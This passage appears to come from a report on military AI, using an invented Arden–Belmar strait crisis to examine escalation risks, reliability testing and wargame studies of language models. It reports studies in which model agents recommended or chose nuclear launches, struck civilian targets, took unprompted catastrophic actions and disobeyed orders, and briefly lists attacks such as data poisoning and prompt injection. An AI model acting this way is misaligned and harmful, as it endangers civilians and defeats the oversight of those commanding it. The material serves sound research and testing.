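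A limited order can also lead to a more serious action than anyone intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front as part of a planned test. The software was designed to choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody involved knew it could do that. If the aircraft in front had belonged to Belmar, the launch would have been accidental escalation.

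Besides the instruction "self-defence only", the planning software needs a record of what else each target does for Belmar, and the officer who approves the plan needs to see that record. If somebody had compiled it, software could check every target against it more reliably than tired staff could.

### A lost picture taken for an attack

On the fourth day, a failed software update shuts off every screen at Arden's headquarters. An enemy planning a strike would also want to disable headquarters first, so the failure could look like an attack. Johnson warns in his Modern War Institute essay that attacks on command systems may create "use it or lose it" pressure, in which leaders feel they must use their weapons while they still can. A fault mistaken for an attack could create the same pressure.

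How alarming a blackout should be depends partly on how often the layer fails on its own. In an invented example, Arden's officers think Belmar has a 1 percent chance of attacking in any given hour. An attack would black out the layer nine times in ten, and ordinary faults black it out in one hour in a hundred. In 10,000 such hours, there would be 100 attacks, causing 90 blackouts, and faults would cause 99 more in the other 9,900 hours. Attacks would therefore cause 90 of the 189 blackouts, or about 48 percent.

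If engineers then make the layer ten times more reliable, faults cause only about ten blackouts, and attacks cause 90 percent of the total. Greater reliability still helps because officers have far fewer blackouts to interpret. But each blackout becomes more alarming, and officers who overrate the layer's reliability will be more alarmed than the evidence warrants.

With separate tools, a failed update would probably blank one screen while the others showed no unusual activity at sea. A shared layer removes that comparison, so headquarters needs another way to tell a fault from an attack, such as a radio link to the frigate that doesn't depend on the layer. Belmar's commanders have the same problem in reverse. If Arden's frigate jams Belmar's radar for too long, they must decide what the blank screen means.

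### Overconfidence in one's own chances

The last path requires no sudden error. War harms both sides, so there should usually be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that even rational leaders may fail to reach one because each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff about it. They may also fail because neither side can trust the other to keep the deal.

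A simple example shows how private information can lead to war. Suppose control of the strait is worth 100 points, the winner of a war takes all of it, and each side loses 10 points by fighting. If both sides think Arden has a 50 percent chance of winning, Arden expects a war to leave it with 40 points, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. Belmar also wants at least 40, so it will let Arden have up to 60. Any deal that gives Arden between 40 and 60 points avoids a war.

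Then Arden's planning software estimates that Arden has a 75 percent chance of winning. Arden now wants at least 65 and Belmar still offers no more than 60, so no deal is acceptable to both. Peaceful deals disappear when the gap between the two sides' estimates is worth more than their combined costs of fighting. Here the gap is worth 25 points and the costs total 20.

Miscalculation can happen even when the software is right. If AI has raised Arden's chance of winning to 75 percent and Belmar knows it, Belmar will accept a worse split and there is still no reason to fight. But Arden may not want to reveal how its software finds submarines, since Belmar would then learn to hide them. If Arden keeps this secret, Belmar may miscalculate by underestimating Arden's chance of winning.

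Fearon's problem of trust also limits what any information system can do. If Arden fears that Belmar would use a concession to fortify the island and demand more, even perfect knowledge of today's forces would not remove that fear.

### The case that AI gives leaders more time

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reviews the arguments on both sides. He writes about nuclear weapons, but most of the reasoning applies to the strait. Faster detection of a threat could give the person who must respond more time to think carefully. Tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes that software might avoid. Armed forces also want their systems to work, which gives them good reason to test them and keep control of them.

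The shared layer could give the captain more time to decide how to respond to the patrol boats. Suppose the boats are 15 minutes away and staff need 10 minutes to identify them and prepare options, which leaves the captain 5 minutes to think. If the shared layer cuts the staff work to 2 minutes, the captain has 13, long enough to radio the boats and wait for an answer.

This works only if the captain keeps the spare minutes. Johnson concedes in his 2023 article that AI tools can give commanders more time to deliberate, but he expects the tools to speed up the war as a whole and so take that time away. An exercise could help settle this by running the same crisis with and without the shared layer, with the boats arriving at the same moment each time. If supporters are right, captains with the layer will make more checks before they decide and will misjudge the boats less often. If they only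 decide sooner and make as many errors as captains without it, the layer has not prevented miscalculation.

### The case that distrust makes leaders careful

Horowitz includes the argument that the risks of AI could make decision-makers more cautious about where they rely on algorithms. Nuclear strategy offers a rough precedent. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of several books on the subject, finds support, even among sceptical authors, for the idea that fear of inadvertent escalation discourages war between states that can destroy each other.

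However, leaders have to feel the fear at the right time. Horowitz describes a cycle that many technologies go through. At first, people overestimate a new tool and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. After some disappointments, there may be a "trust gap", in which people underestimate the tool. Expectations match performance only later. The argument from caution fits the middle of this cycle, but the danger of miscalculation is probably greatest at the start. Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn also found that people with little knowledge of AI tended to be overconfident in it, which counts against the argument.

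Distrust can also be dangerous, because a captain who distrusts the layer may dismiss its correct report that the boats are answering a distress call. But Horowitz grants that a little too much doubt could be a useful safeguard when a system reports an incoming attack.

To test the argument, researchers could give officers identical reports, credited to AI in half the cases and to human staff in the rest. If officers are more cautious with AI, they would ask for a second source more often when a report was credited to it, but would be no more likely to dismiss warnings that turn out to be true. This caution would also have to last through several months in which the AI was right nearly every time.

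### The case that institutions matter more than the algorithm

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that AI will change war as much as either side expects. He draws on economics to argue that as prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgement about what to want become more valuable. For example, a forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

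Companies have succeeded with AI where they have plenty of representative data, clear goals and stable rules. Lindsay examines eight conditions that favour machine learning and finds nearly all hard to meet in war, which is rare, changes quickly and has disputed goals. The exception is tolerance for error, which armies often have. He expects AI to work best on well-defined problems inside orderly organisations, such as supply and administration.

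He also revives a warning from the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test its software under realistic conditions, because the enemy could change its weapons and decoys at the time of an attack. Programmers made other military software reliable by fixing it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. A naval crisis lasts for days, so Arden's engineers could still fix some faults, but they could hardly do so while the patrol boats are approaching.

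Lindsay's argument is partly dated because it treats the AI of his day as automated prediction, and models have improved greatly since then. Software agents now carry out long tasks that involve many choices, and a capable model may even reason well about a crisis unlike any before it. But there are no records of such a crisis to check its reasoning against beforehand, and no model can settle what Arden's government is willing to risk for an island. Lindsay's argument also suggests that AI will help more with identifying patrol boats, a fairly stable problem with years of peacetime examples, than with judging whether Belmar means to attack.

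A fair test would try a stronger and a weaker model in each of two headquarters, one with clean data and clear procedures and one without them. Lindsay would expect errors to depend mainly on the headquarters. If the stronger model removed most of the errors in both, the algorithm would matter more than he thinks.

### The case that AI makes miscalculation more likely

Critics worry about speed, opacity and false confidence. Speed matters most when both sides can act quickly. If Arden's layer can plan a strike in two minutes, Belmar's commanders have less time to wait for more information, and Arden must plan for the possibility that they will act hastily. Horowitz notes that fear of losing a conventional war quickly could push states towards riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning of an attack.

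A model's opacity makes its errors harder to catch. A captain can press a human analyst to explain a conclusion and learn that it depends on a single blurry image, but a model may produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached the label. People can then easily become too confident in the output. In his 2023 article, Johnson suggests that people defer to machines because they presume the output is scientific, because the machine works faster than they can follow, or because they fear being outsmarted. He expects mistaken beliefs about an adversary to grow during a crisis, since nobody will have time for the subtle signals that might correct them.

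Johnson admits that his argument is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation. Horowitz says much the same about the whole debate. The mechanisms are plausible, and several appear in the strait without far-fetched assumptions, but this does not show how often they would occur or whether they would outweigh the errors AI prevents.

Researchers can measure officers' confidence during an exercise by asking how sure they are of each judgement, then compare it with how often they are right. Critics would predict that a shared layer makes officers much surer but only slightly more accurate, especially about intentions. Their case would be considerably weaker if confidence and accuracy rose together and officers could still spot when the layer was wrong.

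### The five paths and the three design choices

Arden's engineers can use coupling, automation and data sharing to influence each path. The entries below come from reasoning about the strait, not from measurements.

| Path | Tighter coupling | More automation | More data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or stale picture | Leaves less time to catch the error before someone acts on it | Reduces lost messages and copying slips, but removes people who might question a label | Brings in missing facts such as the distress call, but spreads a wrong record to everyone |
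| Wrong reading of intent | Leaves less time to contact the other side | Can make the model's reading everyone's starting point | Adds evidence of what the adversary is doing, but little about why, and may reduce rival interpretations |
| Action wider than intended | Lets a plan start before leaders have seen its full extent | Can add targets nobody asked for, or check each target against the government's limits | Helps planners see what else a target does, if somebody has recorded it |
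| Lost picture taken for an attack | Can turn an outage directly into an alert | Can diagnose faults faster, but may leave staff out of practice at working by hand | Lets one fault darken every screen |
| Overconfidence | Favours plans that work only if everything goes quickly and well | Can give rough guesses the look of precise odds | Improves knowledge of one's own forces, but can put the same optimistic assumption into every estimate |

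## Testing whether the AI is reliable in wartime conditions

Arden's hazard analysis showed how a wrong label on four patrol boats could start a war, but not how often the model makes such errors. Only testing can measure that rate, and testers must first define what "reliable" means.

### Turning "reliable" into a claim

The British Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), treats dependability as something a system has only in a given context, which includes the task, the environment and the people involved. It uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions that a model's designers had in mind. Nobody can expect a model to be reliable outside that domain, and the directive warns that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour inside it either.

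A claim that a test could prove wrong has five parts. Arden might write this one for its vessel labels:

| Part of the claim | Vessel labels in the strait |
|---|---|
| Task | Label small boats near the frigate "attacking", "not attacking" or "unknown" |
| Operating conditions | Day or night, up to ten boats, radar and cameras both working |
| Acceptable error | At most 1 in 100 harmless boats gets the label "attacking" |
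| Confidence | 95 percent |
| Consequence of failure | The captain may fire on a rescue crew |

The last row should determine the two above it. JSP 936 requires teams to demonstrate performance to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. A supply officer who uses the same layer to forecast fuel demand could probably tolerate 1 error in 20.

One claim is not enough, because a model that labelled every boat "not attacking" would pass this one. Arden also needs a limit on missed attacks and a claim about what happens outside the stated conditions. For example, if Belmar jams the radar, the model should answer "unknown". Arden also needs to limit how often the model gives that answer, because a model that always answered "unknown" would be safe but useless.

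Arden should also measure how well its sailors do the job now. If lookouts mislabel 3 harmless boats in 100 and the model mislabels 1, rejecting the model because it isn't perfect would lead to avoidable deaths. JSP 936 allows for this comparison with a standard called "Globally At Least Equivalent", under which the new method must do at least as well overall as the old one. But a model could meet this overall standard by beating the lookouts on calm days, which are most days, while doing much worse than them during an attack.

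### What 300 clean trials can establish

Suppose Arden's testers run 300 independent trials with harmless boats, and the model never labels one "attacking". The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure is (1 − p)^300. The testers set that chance at 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the AI completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. A true rate of 2 percent would produce a clean run only about once in 430 attempts, so the testers can reasonably rule it out. They can't rule out a rate of half a percent, which would produce a clean run more than one time in five. When no trial fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials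 raises the bound from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

Whether a 1 percent error rate is low enough depends on how often people use the model. On a day when NATO monitors 30,000 air movements, a model that mislabelled 1 percent of them would make 300 mistakes.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. Three hundred video frames of the same ten boats, or 300 rewordings of ten intelligence reports, are closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without an error give an upper bound of 26 percent on the error rate.

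A test result holds only for conditions like those in the test. If 270 trials took place in clear conditions and 30 under jamming, the upper bound on the failure rate under jamming is about 10 percent, even if the bound for all 300 trials is much lower. The trials provide no bound for a type of boat that never appeared in them.

Developers can also spoil the result by fixing the model after a failure and rerunning the same 300 cases. To prevent this, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the US Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI, requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and is never shown to the developers.

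### Testing a general-purpose model

Nobody can list every task of a general-purpose model in advance, but testers can start with logs of what staff ask it. They can sort the requests by how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be, and take most of their sample from the most serious group. If staff start making a new kind of serious request, administrators can block it until somebody has tested the model on it.

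Testers should check each statement in the AI's output against its source and count fabrications separately from minor errors. JSP 936 warns that credible but incorrect output from language models may mislead operators into poor decisions. For example, a summary of intercepted messages with nineteen accurate sentences and one invented order to open fire would be 95 percent accurate but extremely dangerous. Testers should also record omissions that would have changed a decision, such as a missing distress call.

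Language models can also change their answers when the wording or settings change. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) describes a civilian experiment whose design military testers could copy. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. They compared the results across eight configurations, ran an unchanged set-up five times, and checked the output against labels from human coders. The repeated runs show how much the answers vary by chance, so the researchers can tell whether a new configuration changes them by more than that. They need the human labels because a model can give the same wrong answer five times in a row. Intelligence staff also sort short texts into categories, but some of their texts come from people trying to deceive them.

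Arden could run a similar test on intercepted messages. "Boats leaving harbour fast" and "boats departing port at speed" should lead to the same assessment. Adding "to pick up survivors" should change it.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 percent of the labels it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. If only 70 percent are right, a captain relying on the model will trust those labels too much, even if its overall accuracy is high. Testers need to check calibration separately in hard conditions, since a model could be well calibrated in clear weather but far too confident in fog.

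Errors can also pass between agents. Suppose a task takes five steps, and each is done correctly 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the whole task is done correctly about 90 percent of the time (0.98^5). The real figure could be higher, because later steps may catch earlier mistakes, or lower, because agents may drop each other's caveats. If one agent writes "probably hostile" and the next shortens it to "hostile", every later step treats the label as certain. Testers can measure this by planting a known error in the first step and recording how many later steps it affects.

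### What war adds

*White paper* (2026), a paper on bringing civilian research into defence, notes that operational conditions can differ from field tests, which weakens any assurance based on testing alone. War causes a lot of distribution shift, the statistical term for a change in the data that a model receives.

In wartime, the model may encounter unfamiliar equipment. Belmar may have hidden a new type of boat, or put missiles on fishing boats. Arden can leave a few known types out of training and check whether the model labels them "unknown", but Arden can't run this test with a boat it has never seen.

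Labelled examples of real attacks are also scarce. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that data limits military AI more than algorithms do. In one of its studies, a computer vision model failed on sonar images because the sensor data was poor. A stronger model might not have helped much, since it would also have lacked the detail that the sensor never recorded.

Simulation can fill some gaps, but JSP 936 cautions that AI can respond to different features of the data than a person does. A simulated patrol boat may look perfect to a naval officer and still differ from a real one in ways that affect the model. Good simulations of enemy equipment are also scarce. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, testers of recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence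 community had validated.

Jammed and missing inputs are easier to reproduce. Testers can remove the radar, the cameras, or both, and can delay a feed by ten minutes or freeze it. A frozen feed is the worst of these because the screen looks normal. The layer passes if it detects the loss and lowers its confidence.

Deception undermines the 300-trial calculation because an adversary looks for failures, while the calculation assumes they happen by chance. If the model fails on 1 percent of boats because of a particular paint scheme, Belmar only has to discover the scheme and repaint its fleet. The failure rate in the strait could then approach 100 percent without any change to the model.

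The mix of cases also changes. Suppose the model flags 90 percent of attacking boats and 5 percent of harmless ones. In a test set with 100 boats of each kind, it raises 95 alarms, and 90 of them are right. In the real strait, perhaps 1 approaching boat in 100 is attacking. Out of 1,000 boats, the model then flags 9 of the 10 attackers and about 50 harmless boats, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are right. The model's error rates are the same in both places, but the test result will mislead anyone who assumes that the strait has the same mix of boats as the test set.

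### From one component to the whole workflow

Testing should begin with cheap, easily repeated tests and move to expensive ones only when those go well.

Arden's testers would start by testing each model alone on data its developers have never seen. Thousands of trials are practical at this stage. Next, they would connect the model to the rest of the layer. The American manual requires testers to evaluate a model together with the other components and the people who use it, and to consider the combined results where a system contains several models. A classifier that passed on its own may fail at this stage because the layer shrinks its images to save bandwidth, or because the map has no symbol for "unknown" and displays boats with that label as hostile.

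The next stage tests the whole workflow, from sensor to order, with real officers filling the roles. CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. So the testers should measure what Arden cares about, such as how often the captain reaches the right decision and how long it takes, with and without the layer. Separate tests are needed for whether officers catch the model's mistakes and for what advice a language model gives in a crisis.

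In the adversarial exercise, a separate team tries to make the workflow fail. The American manual requires tests that cover several kinds of attack on AI, including data poisoning, evasion (presenting inputs that the model will misread), and extraction and interrogation, which are ways of getting information out of a model. Language models are also vulnerable because they can treat text inside a document as an instruction from the user. The team should be free to combine these attacks with ordinary tricks such as decoys and false radio messages, and its detailed results should stay secret.

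The last stage of testing is limited fielding. At first the layer can run on one frigate alongside the existing process, with nobody acting on its output, while staff record every disagreement between the two. If that goes well, the captain can start using it for a few functions. Arden should decide before fielding begins which results would make it withdraw the layer, because people will have grown attached to it by the time the results come in. The American manual expects testers to support automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

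Peacetime deployment produces plenty of evidence about false alarms, since thousands of harmless boats pass by, but almost none about missed attacks. A year at sea without an attack therefore can't replace the adversarial exercise.

### Retesting after each change

A new model can be better on average but worse at something that matters. Suppose the old and new models are tested on the same 300 cases, and each fails on a different 3. Their scores are the same, but Arden's sailors have learned to distrust the old model's labels in heavy rain and know nothing about the new model's weak spots.

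Testers therefore need regression tests, which repeat old cases to find out whether an update has broken something that used to work. JSP 936 requires them alongside tests of the new behaviour. When a team moves AI to different hardware or gives it different inputs, the directive also requires the team to analyse what has changed. On a shared layer, the dependency map shows which components to retest. Replacing the vision model means retesting everything that depends on it, including the supply forecast.

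American policy leaves little time for such testing. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered its AI office to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It also makes usage and mission impact the main basis for funding AI projects.

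There is a reasonable case for speed, because if the new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, each month of testing is a month of avoidable mistakes. But the tests are needed to find out whether it does make fewer mistakes on Arden's tasks. High usage is not proof that it does, because people may use a tool without noticing its errors.

Automated tests of labels and summaries can probably be finished within 30 days, but most exercises with crews take longer. Each application could keep its own model version, so that the supply office gets the new model immediately while the frigate keeps the old one until the longer tests are finished. Otherwise, an update approved for office work could reach the captain's threat summary the same day. Engineers would have to maintain several versions, however.

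### British and American rules

JSP 936 applies to AI for command and control, decision support and logistics planning. It also asks teams to record where data came from, consider failures that cascade between systems, and monitor performance in use. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Approval depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, and the most serious cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or to ministers.

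JSP 936 contains no numerical scale of dependability, and the officials who own a risk judge whether the evidence is good enough. *Beyond accuracy* found that 37 British and EU documents on assurance for public services similarly call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since no single error rate could suit both fuel forecasts and threat warnings. But a reviewer learns very little from the phrase "compliant with JSP 936" without seeing the claim and the threshold behind it.

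The directive also exempts common office tools when the material they produce poses a low risk. On a shared layer, that risk needs regular checks because a summary written for a routine meeting can end up in a planning document.

The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the remaining practical challenges in applying the directive.

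The American operational testing manual is more specific about test data and attacks. However, the version issued in December 2024 does not apply to generative AI, which includes large language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intended to add both once test procedures had matured. As worded, the manual would cover Maven's vision models but not the language models that summarise and search their output.

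Other American guidance fills part of the gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting programme. It found explicit coverage of AI testing only when it included supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, because the core rules on software testing don't contain everything a programme needs. Relying on supplementary guidance matters more since the January memorandum, which set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not in statute and would presumably find guidance easier to waive than law.

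The rules may soon change again. In March 2026, the Pentagon told GAO that it planned to revise its policies on testing weapon systems by the end of the year.

### What American testers have published

DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025 doesn't list the Maven Smart System (MSS) among its Army or department-wide programmes, so it provides no independent public evaluation of the system. Other offices also run tests and may still have tested it, and some results may be secret.

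The report does cover other systems that share information between many users, including the Medical Common Operating Picture, a web platform that shows commanders the state of medical units, supplies and treatment facilities. DOT&E judged it not operationally effective, based on a test in November 2023. The platform did not accurately display data from outside sources, and users had to open other systems to get correct information. It was important that they still had those systems. The programme has since added data sources and planned another test for fiscal year 2026. An AI model did not cause the fault, but AI built on such a platform would have started from the same bad data.

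Testers of related medical software found that patient data did not consistently move from one application to the next. Medical staff could therefore lack information about earlier medicines and treatments, even if each application worked properly by itself.

The Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, which connects six components for American cyber forces, shows how hard it is to test a whole system. Nobody ran an operational test of the full architecture in fiscal year 2025. The components follow separate schedules and change constantly, and DOT&E found that the armed services kept fielding capabilities without enough testing. A shared AI layer with monthly model updates would probably be even harder to test.

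The overall figures cover everything from rifles to missiles, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. DOT&E examined the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. It could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found 4 effective, or 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, the drop could easily be due to chance. DOT&E also lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, which is perhaps more worrying.

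DOT&E wants more specialists in software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of AI, and it plans to study which skills the testing workforce has lost to recent cuts. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to justify steep cuts to DOT&E. They also want to know why he has classified weapons reports that the office used to publish.

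## Testing what language models advise in a crisis

Arden's testers can count the errors in vessel labels because each label is either right or wrong. They can't score advice this way when the captain asks the shared layer's language model what to do about four approaching patrol boats, because experienced officers would disagree about the right answer. Researchers therefore run models through simulated crises many times and record what the models recommend, how forceful the recommendations are and what changes them. The advice models give has mattered in practice since at least 2023, when the US military reportedly began trying out five language models in a simulated conflict, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute at Stanford University.

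### How a crisis simulation works

A simulation of the strait would have six parts:

- Roles. One copy of the model plays Arden's leader and another plays Belmar's, each with a short description of its country's history and aims.
- A scenario, which is a page or so of text about the island, the frigate and the boats.
- Permitted actions, usually a fixed list that runs from peace talks to a nuclear strike.
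- Turns. Both sides choose, a program or another language model works out the result, and everyone gets an updated situation.
- Repeated runs, because a model's output is partly random and the same crisis can end differently each time.
- An escalation score, which gives each action a number of points so that researchers can compare runs.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models in simulations where eight nations, all played by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused the design and describes it in detail. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national security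 experts in a US–China wargame. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers.

Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old. The newer studies cover more recent models and show how much the results depend on the test.

### One model, three very different results

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appears in three studies from 2026, and it looks like a different model in each.

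*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has by far the largest sample. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to the escalation scenarios and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

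Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, but a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the top of the scale.

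Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advises the only nuclear power in a ten-round contest whose first nine rounds are already written. A nuclear launch in the last round wins the game, and the other side cannot retaliate. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
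|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options for a real nuclear-armed state | Nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Reached the "tactical nuclear use" level or higher in 64 percent of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move for the only nuclear power | Launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs |

The gap probably comes mostly from what each test rewards. In Touchent's prompt, the leadership expects to win, and there is no mention of civilians. Jensen's scenarios have no winner. In Payne's game, the side that picks the more escalatory action gains territory, so a restrained player tends to lose. That rule also weakens one of Payne's most striking findings, that no model ever used any of the eight options for making a concession. The finding may reflect how the models reason about concessions, but the rules made conceding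 a losing move.

So none of these percentages is the chance that GPT-5.2 would advise a nuclear attack in a real crisis. Comparisons within a study are more useful, especially when the researchers changed only one thing.

### What changes the advice

Deadlines seem to change the models' behavior a great deal. Nine of Payne's games had no stated time limit and twelve had one. Payne's scale puts tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from six wins in six games to two in six. In one game, Claude was close to total victory, took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 suddenly threatened a strategic nuclear strike. But the deadline games also used different scenarios,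 so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Arden could do so by running the patrol boat scenario twice, once with the boats 15 minutes away and once with no time given.

The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. Jensen and colleagues found that the eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in an average of 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But in an earlier benchmark led by Jensen, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so a ministry shouldn't assume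 that either ranking will hold for its own system.

Small changes in wording had less effect. Jensen's team added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

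The language of the prompt had a much larger effect on a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones when its side was already winning. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. When launching was the only way to avoid defeat, the rates were nearly the same, at 97 and 90 percent. When its side was winning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of English runs, 13 percent of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

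Touchent tested whether the cause was the language of the question or of the reasoning by giving Claude Sonnet an English prompt and telling it which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. A multinational headquarters that tests its models only in English could therefore miss a serious problem in another working language.

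Good behaviour on one subject may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in Jensen's escalation scenarios and never chose to use nuclear weapons. But it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### Rare runs and safe-looking averages

A model's average score can hide a rare nuclear attack. On the scale that Rivera's team used, a nuclear attack gets 60 points. If one model scores 3 in each of 100 runs, and another scores 1 in 99 runs but launches a nuclear attack in the last, the second has the lower average, at about 1.6. A ministry that compared only the averages would buy the second model.

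In Jensen's benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other, in 1.9 percent.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found a similar pattern in targeting. Six nations fought a simulated air war for 14 turns, and each could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and counted strikes on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Deliberately attacking such targets breaks the laws of war. Llama averaged 3.47 of these strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90.

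Gemini's roughly 27 civilian strikes all occurred in about five runs, an average of more than five in each. About five in six of its runs had none, which is why its overall average looks small for a run with up to 252 actions. A tester who ran Gemini only three times would have had a 58 percent chance of seeing no civilian strikes.

Short tests can also miss problems. Drinkall used records of past attacks to give every strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station, an expected number of civilian deaths. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are useful only for comparing models and turns, because the real toll of a strike depends on factors such as the time of day and whether anyone gave a warning. Half of the 30 permitted actions were strikes, which may also have encouraged the models to attack.

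Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones in the older wargames by Rivera's team, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, looked for such cases on a larger scale, with 14,400 simulations of 12 models acting as autonomous agents. Some agents took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some disobeyed orders. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. Some of the rarest cases appeared only when the researchers ran a scenario 1,000 times.

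The 300 trials that were enough for the vessel labels are too few for cases this rare. If a model gives disastrous advice once in 1,000 runs on average, even a test of 1,000 runs has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it.

### Why inconsistency is a separate problem

A model whose advice is peaceful on average can still give different answers to the same prompt. In Jensen's benchmark, all five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of escalation prompts. For 24 percent of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this most often, on 42 percent of prompts, and most of its nuclear answers came from those prompts.

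Language models give inconsistent advice even when the questions aren't multiple choice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had five older models answer in their own words and found that the answers differed in substance as well as phrasing. The models were more consistent when the question concerned a specific incident, probably because fewer responses made sense.

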